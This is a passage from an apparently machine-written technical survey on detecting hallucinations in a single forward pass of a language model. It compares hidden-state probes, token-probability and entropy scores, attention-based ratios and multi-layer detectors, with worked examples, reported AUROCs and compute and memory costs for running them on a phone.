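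For a 3,072-number state, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | What it assumes | Numbers stored | Multiply-adds per score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference between means | The groups differ in their averages and spread about equally in every direction | 3,073 | 3,072 |
| Logistic probe | A flat boundary separates the groups reasonably well | 3,073 | 3,072 |
| Mahalanobis distance from right answers | Right answers form one cloud, and errors lie outside it | 9.4 million | 9.4 million |
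| SAPLMA network | The boundary may curve, and there are enough labels to learn its shape | 828,000 | 827,000 |

It isn't clear how much a nonlinear probe improves on a linear one. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that linear probes miss nonlinear patterns and reports better token-level detection with a small network. But when Su and colleagues varied the depth of their network from two to six layers, its accuracy stayed between 71.6% and 72.9%. A linear probe is therefore a sensible starting point, especially for a developer with only a few thousand labels.

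The training data can matter more than the type of classifier. Azaria and Mitchell trained their classifier, SAPLMA, on true and false statements that they gave language models to read, rather than on text the models wrote. Su and colleagues tested SAPLMA on text written by six language models, with human labels for each sentence. The correlation between its scores and the labels was between −0.14 and 0.05, so the scores were essentially useless. Su and colleagues suggest that the classifier had overfitted to statements the language model hadn't generated. When Li and colleagues trained SAPLMA on models' own answers, it was among the better detectors in their benchmark.

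### Where the labels come from

Searching an answer for the reference text takes little compute but makes mistakes. A search for "January 2021" marks the answer "2021" as wrong, while a search for "2021" accepts the false answer "Biden took office in 2020 and signed the rescue plan in 2021". Salehmohamed and colleagues try to catch paraphrases with a second check, which accepts an answer if its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.72 with the reference's, but two sentences that differ only in a year can have very similar embeddings.

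A judge model can handle differences in wording better. Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the question, any context and the reference answers, and asked it to label each response as correct, hallucinated or an abstention. They excluded abstentions from the evaluation. Salehmohamed and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to judge whether answers were supported by a passage, and trained their probes on its labels. The judge also supplied the test labels, so a probe that reproduced its mistakes would have scored well.

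MIND, a method from Su and colleagues, creates labels from Wikipedia without references or a judge. It cuts an article off just before a randomly chosen entity, such as a name or date, and the language model completes the sentence. The continuation counts as correct if it starts with the missing entity and as a hallucination if the entity doesn't appear at all. For example, if the article said "Biden was born in Scranton" and was cut off before "Scranton", the continuation "Scranton" would count as correct and "Chicago" as a hallucination. "Pennsylvania" would also count as a hallucination, even though it is true.

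Despite these errors, the labels were good enough to train a useful detector. MIND's scores had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.52 with human labels for sentences, depending on the language model. Training on 5,000 automatic labels gave no better accuracy than training on about 4,000. The detector worked better when it was trained on text from the model it would monitor. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, the correlation was 0.49 after training on its own text and 0.24 after training on text by OPT, an older model of similar size.

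### Learning from disagreement instead of truth

A semantic entropy probe learns to predict how much a model's answers to a question would disagree. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) first had a model answer each training question once and saved a hidden state. They then sampled ten more answers to calculate the semantic entropy and labelled it as high or low, using the cut-off that kept the entropies in each group as close as possible to the group's average. Then they fitted a logistic regression to predict the label from the saved state. The trained probe can make this prediction without sampling more answers.

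The training questions don't need reference answers, so a developer could use any suitable questions, even ones nobody has answered. But the probe misses the same errors as semantic entropy. If the assistant answers "2020" every time, even a perfect semantic entropy probe would rate the Biden answer as low risk. A probe trained on correctness labels might catch the error.

Kossen and colleagues tested five models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters on four question-answering datasets. Their probes distinguished high from low entropy with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. The probes detected errors about as well as probes trained on correctness when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and better when the test dataset was missing from the training data. In the second case, their average advantage was 9.9 AUROC points (standard error 2.9) for Phi-3 Mini, the 3.8-billion-parameter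 model, and 7.7 points for Llama 2 7B. Sampling ten answers still worked better than either kind of probe.

One possible reason semantic entropy probes do better on new data, according to Kossen and colleagues, is that uncertainty is a property of the model itself, while correctness also depends on facts outside it. A probe trained on correctness may instead learn which subjects the model does well on in one dataset. Semantic entropy probes aren't always the better choice, though. With Llama 3.2 3B and training data from each test dataset, SAPLMA averaged 0.76 on Li and colleagues' question-answering tasks, against 0.66 for semantic entropy probes.

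### What a successful probe shows

If a probe works on answers it wasn't trained on, the hidden state contains information from which a simple formula can predict errors. Researchers call this information decodable, but the model may not use it when choosing words. They can test whether it does by steering the model, which means changing the hidden state along the direction given by the probe's weights, and checking whether the output changes. In *A Single Direction of Truth* (2025), logistic probes identified unsupported text in news summaries with an F1 of 0.98 on Gemma 2 9B. The paper notes that this result doesn't establish causality, which it tests separately by steering.

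A successful probe does not show that the model represents truth, because the probe may be detecting something that merely goes along with errors in the training data. Kossen and colleagues found unusually high probe scores for Llama 2 7B on the biomedical question set BioASQ, even at early layers. Many of those questions have yes-or-no answers, which leave little room for different meanings. A probe that only recognised yes-or-no questions would predict semantic entropy well on this dataset without any information about whether a particular answer is right.

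Testing a probe on negated statements can reveal another shortcut. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that a linear classifier trained only on affirmative statements fails on statements containing words like "not". If the classifier had learned a general direction for truth, adding "not" should not have affected its accuracy. A classifier trained on both kinds of statement worked on new topics, so the failure was partly due to the narrow training data.

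Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe relied on shortcuts by giving Llama 2 7B passages that contained the answers to TriviaQA questions. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe also predicted a lower chance of high entropy, although it had never been trained on questions with passages. This suggests it was tracking the model's uncertainty and not just the type of question.

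For an application that only shows warnings, the link between the decoded information and errors must hold for its users' questions, but it doesn't matter whether the model uses that information. Mrykhin and Malykh trained linear probes for Gemma 3 12B on two of three datasets (trivia, maths and medicine) and tested them on the third. The AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.57, little better than guessing. This is a hard test because the datasets differ a lot in answer format and type of error, but a general-purpose assistant also gets very different kinds of question.

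### Reading the prompt before the answer exists

Semantic entropy probes also work on the last prompt token, before the model has written anything. In Kossen and colleagues' tests, the probes predicted entropy almost as well at that point as after the answer.

Mrykhin and Malykh propose Prompt Embedding Probes, which work both before and after the answer. The "prompt embeddings" are extra vectors, typically three to ten, that the software inserts into the model's input alongside the user's words. Training adjusts these vectors together with the probe's weights, while the language model stays unchanged. The vectors change the hidden states of later tokens, which can make errors easier for the linear probe to detect.

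When the method read the finished answer, it raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.766 to 0.793 for the smallest Qwen3 model and from 0.762 to 0.856 for the 8-billion-parameter one. It clearly improved on the ordinary linear probe in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. When it read only the prompt, it still beat a linear probe that read the finished answer in eight of the nine combinations. It did little to improve transfer to unfamiliar datasets, where its AUROCs were 0.52 to 0.63.

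The improvement requires computation at run time that an ordinary probe doesn't. Inserting vectors at the start of the input, which worked best in six of the nine combinations, changes every hidden state after them. The phone therefore can't reuse the states or KV cache from normal generation and has to process the prompt again, along with the answer if the probe reads it. This counts as a second pass by Badu's definition. For a 60-token prompt, it would add about 0.1 seconds at the speed Google reports. The phone could avoid the second pass by generating the answer with the vectors in place, but they might change the answer. It could also insert them at the end of the text and reuse the cache, but that worked best in only one combination.

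### Scoring names and claims in long answers

If a biography has 20 correct dates and one wrong one, a single score for the whole text doesn't show which date is wrong. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies a linear probe to every token, at a layer about 95% of the way through the model. The probe estimates whether the token belongs to a made-up name, date, citation or other entity, and the entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. A warning can appear almost as soon as the wrong date does.

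To get labels, Obeso and colleagues had models write long answers full of names, dates and citations. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to settle. The researchers counted the last two as hallucinations. A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a separate test with planted errors, the procedure caught 81% of them but also flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be labelling mistakes, and some of its apparent successes may be mistakes that match a wrong label.

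An entity's label covers all its tokens, even if only one is wrong. In "born in 2002", only the final "02" may be wrong. Suppose the probe gives the tokens "20" and "02" risks of 0.1 and 0.8. A loss that treats them separately is $-\ln 0.1 - \ln 0.8 \approx 2.53$, mostly because of the correct "20". A loss based on the highest score in the entity is only $-\ln 0.8 \approx 0.22$. Obeso and colleagues start training with the first kind of loss, which gives the probe feedback on every token, and gradually switch to the second.

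With Llama 3.3 70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87 for entities in long answers, against 0.71 for a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text. Adding small trainable matrices to the model's layers, a technique called LoRA, raised the AUROC to 0.90. The matrices also alter the model's output, so training includes a term that limits the change. Probes trained on long answers worked well on short ones, but training on short answers wasn't enough for long ones.

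Even a probe with a good score can raise several false alarms in a long answer. If a threshold flags 5% of correct entities, an answer with 40 correct names and dates will have two false alarms on average.

*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) tests probes that score text as a model writes it from a supplied source. It compares a linear probe on one hidden state with a probe that takes a weighted average of all the response's hidden states so far. The averaging probe can use evidence from earlier words, but it has to keep their states in memory.

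A detector can also score whole claims, as Han, Band and colleagues (2025) did with linear probes in *Simple factuality probes detect hallucinations in long-form natural language generation*. Scoring claims can catch errors that involve no invented name, such as crediting a real person with someone else's discovery. But the software first has to find where each claim begins and ends. Obeso and colleagues chose to score entities instead because extracting claims usually means waiting for complete sentences and then matching the claims back to the original tokens. If a language model extracts the claims, that step will take far more compute than the probe.

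### What a probe costs to run and to train

The probe needs 3,072 multiply-adds to score a 3,072-number state, while a 3-billion-parameter language model needs roughly 3 billion to produce one token, about a million times as many. The ratio is the same if the probe scores every token. At 16 bits per number, the probe's weights take up 6 kB. A phone with 60 GB/s of memory bandwidth can read them in 0.1 microseconds, compared with 27 milliseconds for the language model's weights. Reading the 1.7 MB of weights in a SAPLMA network would take about 28 microseconds.

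Measured times are longer but still short compared with generation time. Su and colleagues report 0.05 seconds per check for MIND, against 1.52 seconds for Llama 2 7B to write the response. MIND's network needs only about a million multiply-adds, so most of the 0.05 seconds probably went on moving data and starting the calculation. Salehmohamed and colleagues measured 1.3 to 6.7 milliseconds for probes that read all 32 layers, after 4.33 seconds of generation. Neither study timed a probe on a phone, where extracting hidden states from the software that runs the model could take longer than scoring them.

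Training takes much more computation, but the developer can do it on a server before releasing the app. Saving one 3,072-number state for each of 10,000 answers takes 61 MB, and an ordinary computer can easily fit a logistic regression to them. Salehmohamed and colleagues saved every layer for up to 96 tokens, which takes 25 MB per answer, or 250 GB for 10,000. A semantic entropy probe trained on 10,000 questions needs another 100,000 sampled answers. Training Prompt Embedding Probes requires running the language model repeatedly and computing gradients through it, which took Mrykhin and Malykh about 85 minutes on a data-centre GPU for the 8-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA.

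Labelling can cost more than all of this, particularly when it involves people or web searches. Obeso and colleagues describe their own procedure as expensive. They found that one model's labelled answers can train effective probes for another, then published their labelled answers for others to use. A developer who updates the assistant could reuse old labelled answers by having the new model read them. The developer would still have to refit the probe's weights, because the new model's hidden states will differ, and MIND's results suggest that collecting new answers as well is better.

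## What do token probabilities and attention reveal in the same pass?

A fixed formula can turn token probabilities and attention weights into a risk score, so they need less preparation than a probe, although choosing a threshold still requires some labelled answers. Reading the probabilities adds almost no overhead, but reading the attention weights can slow the model down.

### Four ways to measure confidence

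Suppose the assistant writes "Biden took office in 2020" and gives the five tokens these probabilities:

| | Biden | took | office | in | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| Natural logarithm | −0.11 | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.02 | −0.48 |

The mean log-probability of an answer with $T$ tokens is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t.$$

The logarithms in the table add up to −0.88, so the mean is −0.18. Perplexity is $e^{-\bar{\ell}}$, or 1.19 here. It would be 1 if the model had given every token a probability of 100%, and 2 if it had given every token 50%. The mean and perplexity always rank answers in the same order, so they have the same AUROC.

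The other two measures also use the tokens that the model didn't choose. The margin is the gap between the two most likely tokens. If "2021" had the remaining 38%, the margin at the year is 0.62 − 0.38 = 0.24. The entropy at one position adds up over the whole vocabulary:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i.$$

At the year, this gives 0.66. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability, and 0.69 when two tokens have half each.

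Margin and entropy can disagree. If "2020" kept its 62% probability but the remaining 38% were spread evenly over 38 different years, the margin would rise to 0.61, which suggests more confidence, but the entropy would also rise, to 2.05, which suggests less.

The software should record the probabilities before it applies any sampling filter. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.6, only "2020" would remain, and its probability after filtering would be 100%.

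### How length and wording distort the scores

Dividing by $T$ keeps long answers from looking risky just because they are long. A 40-token answer in which every token has a probability of 0.95 has a total log-probability of −2.05, much lower than the Biden answer's −0.88. Its mean is −0.05, which reflects the model's greater confidence at every step.

But averaging can hide a single uncertain token. If the assistant added 15 predictable tokens with a probability of 0.98 each, the perplexity would fall from 1.19 to 1.06, even though the year would be just as uncertain. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), the mean log-probability was about −0.10 for right answers and −0.15 for wrong ones, and the two groups overlapped heavily. Refusals also scored as confident, because "I don't know" is predictable, so an application that uses perplexity has to recognise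 refusals separately.

One remedy is to combine the mean token entropy with the maximum, as *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) does after converting both to a common scale with a reference distribution. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the paper reports the best results among single-pass methods that use only probabilities, and no statistically significant difference from methods that sample several answers.

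Another option is to score each token during decoding. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) learns how to weight the most likely candidates' contributions to the entropy. This training needs labels only for whole answers, but the resulting formula can also score single tokens as they appear. Such scores work best where an error begins. If a tokenizer splits "Chicago" into "Chi" and "cago", any doubt about the city shows up at "Chi", because "cago" is almost certain to follow. *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found this pattern for entropy, and none of the probability signals it tested worked at every position within a hallucinated passage.

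Uncertainty about wording can also look like uncertainty about facts. If a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer but is equally likely to start it with "Saint" or "St", the entropy is 0.69, slightly higher than for the choice between 2020 and 2021. Semantic entropy avoids this problem by grouping answers with the same meaning, but a single pass produces only one answer.

Splitting the right answer's probability between different wordings can cause an error. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) describes a question whose answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave 24% to "Saint", 13% to "C" and 12% to "St", all of which can begin an accepted name. Together these tokens had about half the probability, but the most likely single token was "Mos", with 31%, so the model began a wrong answer.

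### The first token of a short answer

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether the entropy at a single position can replace sampling. Their software skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:" to find the first token with content. It takes the 100 most likely tokens at that position, rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, and computes

$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}.$$

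The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. If the assistant had answered the Biden question with only a year, the score would be 1 − 0.66/4.61 = 0.86. That looks high for a choice of 62% against 38%, so a developer has to set the threshold from data.

Gabriel and Wang asked three models 1,000 questions from PopQA and 1,000 from TriviaQA, and had a 14-billion-parameter model judge the answers. For comparison, they sampled ten more answers per question and measured semantic agreement, the share of samples that meant the same as the original answer. The first-token score had an average AUROC of 0.820, compared with 0.793 for semantic agreement.

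| Dataset | Model | First-token score | Semantic agreement | Significant difference (p < 0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | No |
| PopQA | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.842 | 0.775 | Yes |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | Yes |
| TriviaQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | No |
| TriviaQA | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.727 | 0.724 | No |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | Yes |

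Only three of the six differences were significant, so Gabriel and Wang conclude that the first-token score matches sampling, not that it is generally better. Adding semantic agreement to the first-token score raised the AUROC by only 0.021 on average, so the samples contained little extra information. Gabriel and Wang did not tune the sampling settings. They also did not test perplexity on the same answers, so it isn't clear how much of the result is specific to the first token.

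The method suits a phone well. If the model starts its response with the answer, the score is ready at the end of prefill, because the first token's probabilities come from the last hidden state of the prompt.

However, the prompt told the models to answer in as few words as possible. In a full-sentence answer such as "Biden took office in 2020", the first content token is "Biden", which only repeats the question. The same formula would work at the year, but the software would have to find it, and picking the token with the highest entropy isn't reliable. When Yeom and colleagues asked Qwen3.5 9B for complete sentences, the highest-entropy token began the actual answer in only 20% of 500 responses and was within one token of that point in 32%.

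Even in a short answer, the error can come after a confident first token. For example, Yeom and colleagues describe a model that answered a question about Adam Smith with "Adam Levine". Across nine instruction-tuned models, they found that in 16% to 47% of wrong answers, the tokens that could begin the right answer together had at least 20% of the probability. In about four-fifths of these cases, the model chose one of those tokens and then went wrong. This doesn't prove that the model was close to the right answer, because a high probability for "Adam" may have been for Adam Levine all along.

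### When the model is confident and wrong

If the model had given "2020" a probability of 98%, the margin would be at least 0.96, and the entropy would be about 0.1 if "2021" had the remaining 2%. Both measures would rate this false answer as safer than a correct "2021" with a probability of 62%, so no threshold on either measure could reject the false answer and accept the correct one.

How often models are confidently wrong depends on the task and on what counts as confident. *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) tested three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters on about 6,100 FinQA questions about company filings. It counted an answer as confident if eight new samples all agreed with it, and 15% to 23% of confident answers were wrong. Confident errors made up 19% of all answers from Qwen3 8B but only 5% of those from Llama 3.1 8B. Llama was less accurate overall, but its answers to the same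 question varied much more often.

*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman et al., 2025) re-asked questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, but with different instructions. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, first named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when told to be truthful and accurate. Between 9% and 43% of these wrong answers counted as high-certainty, depending on the model, the dataset and the measure of certainty (first-token probability, margin or semantic entropy). The cut-off was the value that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so a high-certainty answer did not necessarily have a probability near 100%.

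Instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, seems to raise the probability a model assigns to its hallucinations. About 20% of the raw Mistral model's hallucinations had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-tuned version's had a probability of at least 0.9.

Small models may have less of this problem than large ones. Yeom and colleagues studied errors where the model's first token was wrong even though the right answer had substantial probability. The average probability of the wrong token rose from 0.31 in a 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 0.57 in a 72-billion-parameter one. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many that they repeated every time. A phone-sized model therefore makes more errors in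 total, but confidence scores may catch a larger share of them.

### Do hidden states catch confident errors?

Hidden states can reveal some errors that the probabilities miss. On the confident FinQA answers, Wang's linear probes had AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.77, while the best score based on the models' outputs reached only 0.55 to 0.63, even though one of those scores came from asking the model whether its answer was true, which takes a second pass. If people could review only 20% of Qwen3 8B's answers, choosing them with the probe would catch 45% of all its errors, compared with 37% for the true-or-false question.

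The probe's advantage has limits. A probe on a copy of the model with random weights scored 0.625 in a pilot on all answers, because features of the text such as its length or topic can correlate with errors. Wang therefore recommends a baseline of about 0.63 instead of 0.5. Moving a probe between FinQA and TAT-QA, a second financial dataset, lowered its score by 0.07 to 0.16. On TAT-QA itself, the probe did no better over all answers than a classifier that combined the output scores.

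Tan and colleagues tested general-knowledge and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 samples all had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. The table gives the range of AUROCs across four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two datasets:

| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
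| Probe trained on the other dataset | 0.69–0.79 | 0.86–0.92 |
| Probe trained on the same dataset | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy did poorly partly because the test selects errors on which the samples agree. The probes also had an advantage because they were trained specifically on self-consistent errors. They still did worse on these errors than on others, so hidden states help detect self-consistent errors but don't catch them all. Adding a probe on a second model's hidden states helped further, since different models rarely make the same self-consistent errors. With Qwen2.5 7B on the science questions, a 3-billion-parameter second model raised the AUROC from 0.825 to as much as 0.845, but a phone would have to run that model too.

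A probe's AUROC alone doesn't show how much the probe adds to simpler signals. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) first built a classifier from the prompt, the answer's text, token scores and agreement between samples, then added hidden states from two models running at 8 bits. When the models had to recall the official codes of cybersecurity weaknesses and attack techniques, the hidden states raised the AUROC by at most 0.004. The code alone predicted invented entries with an AUROC of 0.98 for Qwen2.5 7B, which left little to improve. On multiple-choice questions, the gain was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.039 for Llama when the classifier could also read the full response. Single-pass detection has no samples to compare, so hidden states could add more there.

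Probabilities and hidden states also seem to carry different information. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), first-token entropy separated confident from uncertain errors better than a probe did, with AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.87 against 0.59 to 0.71. A detector can combine the two with little extra computation. It can also compute entropy from intermediate layers by converting their hidden states into token probabilities.

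### What attention adds when there is a source document

If the user pastes in a biography of Biden, a detector can check how much of the attention at the token "in" went to the biography when the model predicted the year. Each attention head produces its own set of weights $a_j$ over the tokens so far, and a detector can summarise these weights in several ways.

Attention entropy, $-\sum_j a_j \ln a_j$, measures how widely a head spreads its weights. With four tokens and weights of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is 0.94. Equal weights would give the maximum, $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Some newer detectors measure how far a head diverges from equal weights, which for $n$ tokens is

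$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{n} a_j \ln \frac{a_j}{1/n} = \ln n - H,$$

or 0.45 in this example. At a fixed length, this contains the same information as entropy. Across lengths it is easier to compare, because equal weights always give 0. Neither measure shows which tokens received the attention. Many heads put most of their weight on the very first token of the prompt whatever the text says, and they look just as focused as a head that has found the right date.

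Source-attention ratios use the position of the attention. The idea comes from Lookback Lens, a detector that Chuang and colleagues introduced in 2024. For each head, it compares the average weight on a source token with the average weight on a token the model has already generated:

$$r = \frac{\bar{a}_{\text{source}}}{\bar{a}_{\text{source}} + \bar{a}_{\text{generated}}}.$$

Suppose a head gives 60% of its attention to a 1,000-token biography and 40% to the 20 tokens of the answer so far. The average attention per token is 0.0006 for the biography and 0.02 for the answer, so the ratio is 0.03. The ratio is small because the biography has many more tokens, but it is still useful if it differs between supported and unsupported text. A linear classifier learns this difference from labelled answers, using one ratio per head as input. A low ratio in the heads that normally attend to the source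 suggests that the model is continuing its own text instead.

Attention to a source document can help detect unsupported statements, but it is little help when the model answers from memory. Without a document, the model has to recall the year Biden took office from its parameters, and attention weights don't show what it recalled. It could attend to "Biden" and "took office" in the same way whether it goes on to write 2020 or 2021. Even with a document, attention to the source doesn't guarantee a supported answer, because the model might attend to a sentence about the 2020 election and copy the wrong date from it.

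A detector that uses attention can do worse than perplexity. Of the 16 methods that Li and colleagues compared in OpenHalDet, only ICR Probe uses attention maps, which it combines with changes in the hidden state from layer to layer. On answers based on retrieved documents, its AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.60 across four models, while perplexity reached 0.62 to 0.74. ICR Probe doesn't calculate source-attention ratios, so this result doesn't show how well those ratios would work. But perplexity is much easier to obtain, so a developer should check that an attention-based detector beats it.

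### The memory cost of attention maps

A full attention map contains one weight for every pair of tokens, in every head of every layer. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each. For a 1,000-token prompt at 2 bytes per weight, its maps take

$$28 \times 24 \times 1{,}000 \times 1{,}000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.3 \text{ GB}.$$

That is nearly as much as the 1.6 GB of weights in our 4-bit assistant. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so almost half the entries are zero and a compact format could leave them out. The software could also summarise each layer's maps and discard them before computing the next layer's, which would require only 48 MB at a time. But the maps grow with the square of the text's length, so the full set for an 8,000-token document would take 86 GB.

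Detectors such as Lookback Lens need far less memory because they use only the attention of the tokens being generated. Each decoding step produces one row of weights per head, or 28 × 24 × 1,000 × 2 bytes ≈ 1.3 MB in total. Keeping every row for a 45-token answer would take about 60 MB. Reducing each row to a ratio immediately leaves 672 numbers per token, or 1.3 kB.

The bigger obstacle is that fast software often never stores the attention weights. Fused attention kernels, such as FlashAttention, combine the steps of attention into one routine. They process the keys and values in blocks, update a running total and discard each block's weights. This reduces memory traffic but leaves no attention weights for a detector to read. Turning on attention output can therefore force the software to use a slower routine that writes the weights to memory.

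A developer who can modify the software could keep the fused kernel and recompute the needed attention rows from the queries and cached keys. For Llama 3.2 3B with 1,000 tokens in the cache, this takes about 86 million multiply-adds per generated token, or roughly 3% of the model's own computation. A phone with 60 GB/s of memory bandwidth can read the 57 MB of cached keys in about 1 millisecond, compared with 27 milliseconds for our assistant's weights. Using only the most informative heads would reduce this work. A modified kernel could avoid recomputing the rows by adding up the attention to the source as it runs, but someone would have to write a version for each type of processor the app supports.

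## Is it worth reading more than one layer?

A probe on one hidden state doesn't capture how the model arrived at that state. Two answers can end in similar states after different intermediate steps, for example if one layer favours "2021" and a later layer reverses this. Several recent detectors therefore compare layers or combine them.

Storing the extra states is cheap. In a model with 28 layers and 3,072-number states, such as Llama 3.2 3B, the states of one token at every layer take

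$$28 \times 3{,}072 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 172 \text{ kB}$$

at 16 bits, compared with 6 kB for one layer. A 45-token answer takes 7.7 MB. The larger differences in cost come from what each detector calculates from these states.

### Tracking updates and certainty

ICR Probe (Zhang et al., 2025) compares each layer's update to the hidden state with that layer's attention map to estimate what the attention and feed-forward steps contributed. A small neural network then turns the resulting 28 numbers, one per layer, into a risk score.

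*TriLens* (Yang, Gong et al., 2026) tested ICR Probe on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets. ICR Probe's AUROC averaged 0.79, against 0.77 for SAPLMA, the neural network that reads hidden states directly. The gain is small, and ICR Probe also needs attention maps, which fast inference software often doesn't store.

TriLens, their own method, measures how certain the model would be if it had to choose a token from its intermediate results. It relies on a technique called the logit lens, which takes a vector $z$ from inside the model and treats it like the final hidden state. The software applies the model's final normalisation and the matrix $W_U$ that normally produces the logits, then converts the result into probabilities:

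$$p = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{Norm}(z)).$$

TriLens calculates the entropy of these probabilities at three places in every layer: the output of the attention step, the output of the feed-forward step, and the residual stream after both. A 28-layer model gives 84 entropies, which go into a logistic regression or a small neural network.

Entropy does not record which token is most likely. If the attention output gave "2021" near certainty and the feed-forward output did the same for "2020", both entropies would be close to 0 and would not reveal the conflict. Yang and colleagues added a measure of this disagreement, but it changed the AUROC by at most 0.006 in any test.

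With the neural network, TriLens averaged an AUROC of 0.91 and did best in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. With logistic regression, it averaged 0.88, or 0.81 when it used only the residual stream, so the attention and feed-forward outputs added useful information. However, the models read finished sequences in these tests, and at least some of the answers came from the benchmarks, so the results may not carry over to answers that a model writes itself.

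### Compressing nine layers

*LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-Rank Multilinear Decomposition*, by Sharma, Sayem and Ibrahim (2026), presents LOTUS, a method that reads the hidden states of every answer token at nine consecutive layers in the middle and upper part of the model.

Answers vary in length, so LOTUS first summarises each layer across the tokens. For each position in the state vector, it records the highest value, the 95th and 5th percentiles, and the same two percentiles for the change to the next layer. For our model, whose state vector has 3,072 numbers, the table of highest values has 9 rows and 3,072 columns, however long the answer is.

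LOTUS then shrinks each table $X$ with two matrices, a technique called Tucker-2 decomposition:

$$G = U_L^{\top} X\, U_F.$$

For the table of highest values, $U_L$ mixes the nine layers into five combinations, and $U_F$ mixes the 3,072 columns into 64. LOTUS computes both matrices to preserve as much of the variation between answers as possible, which requires no labels. The three shrunken tables contain 896 numbers in total. A random forest computes a risk score from them by averaging the predictions of 200 decision trees.

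LOTUS had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.92 across two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four question-answering datasets. It beat ACT-ViT, a neural network that reads a grid of layers and tokens, in six of the eight combinations of model and dataset.

But one layer was enough to get most of this performance. Sharma and colleagues also compressed the best single layer to 896 numbers and gave them to the same kind of classifier. Across four combinations, its AUROC ranged from 1.28 points below that of LOTUS to 0.65 points above, and the averages were almost equal (0.867 and 0.868). LOTUS hardly improved detection, but it saved memory, because the single-layer version needed about 4.6 times as many stored numbers for its compression step.

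### DRIFT reads one layer at many tokens

*HALT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduced a detector now known as DRIFT. It takes the hidden state of every question token from only one intermediate layer, which the developer chooses in advance. A small transformer with 4 to 30 million parameters turns these states into a risk score. Because the detector doesn't need the answer, it can run while the model starts writing.

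For Gemma 3 4B, the smallest model tested, DRIFT had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.84 on four datasets, compared with 0.58 to 0.77 for semantic entropy. DRIFT's range rose to 0.76 to 0.89 when it also used the answer's tokens.

Bhatnagar and colleagues state that the detector adds less than 0.1% of the computation needed to generate one token, but they give no timings. That figure is too low for the transformer they used in their main tests. It processes every token of the question, so a 20-token question takes 80 to 600 million multiply-adds, or roughly 1% to 9% of the computation a 7-billion-parameter model needs to generate one token. Their smallest alternative, a 3-million-parameter network that takes only one vector as input, does stay below 0.1%. The phone runs either detector only once per question, so it adds very little to the time for a whole answer.

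The simpler design also worked nearly as well. On TriviaQA, the transformer's AUROC was 0.8 points higher than that of a network reading the last question token.

### Prediction of Prediction, step by step

Prediction of Prediction (PoP), the method from Badu, reads every layer at every answer token. It first normalises each hidden state so that layers with large values don't dominate. It then computes the cosine distance between the states of neighbouring layers:

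$$\delta^{(l)} = 1 - \frac{\hat h^{(l)} \cdot \hat h^{(l-1)}}{\lVert \hat h^{(l)} \rVert\, \lVert \hat h^{(l-1)} \rVert}.$$

The distance is 0 if the two states point in the same direction, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they are opposite. For the states $(1, -1, 0)$ and $(1, 0, -1)$, it is 0.5. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so it gives 31 distances per token.

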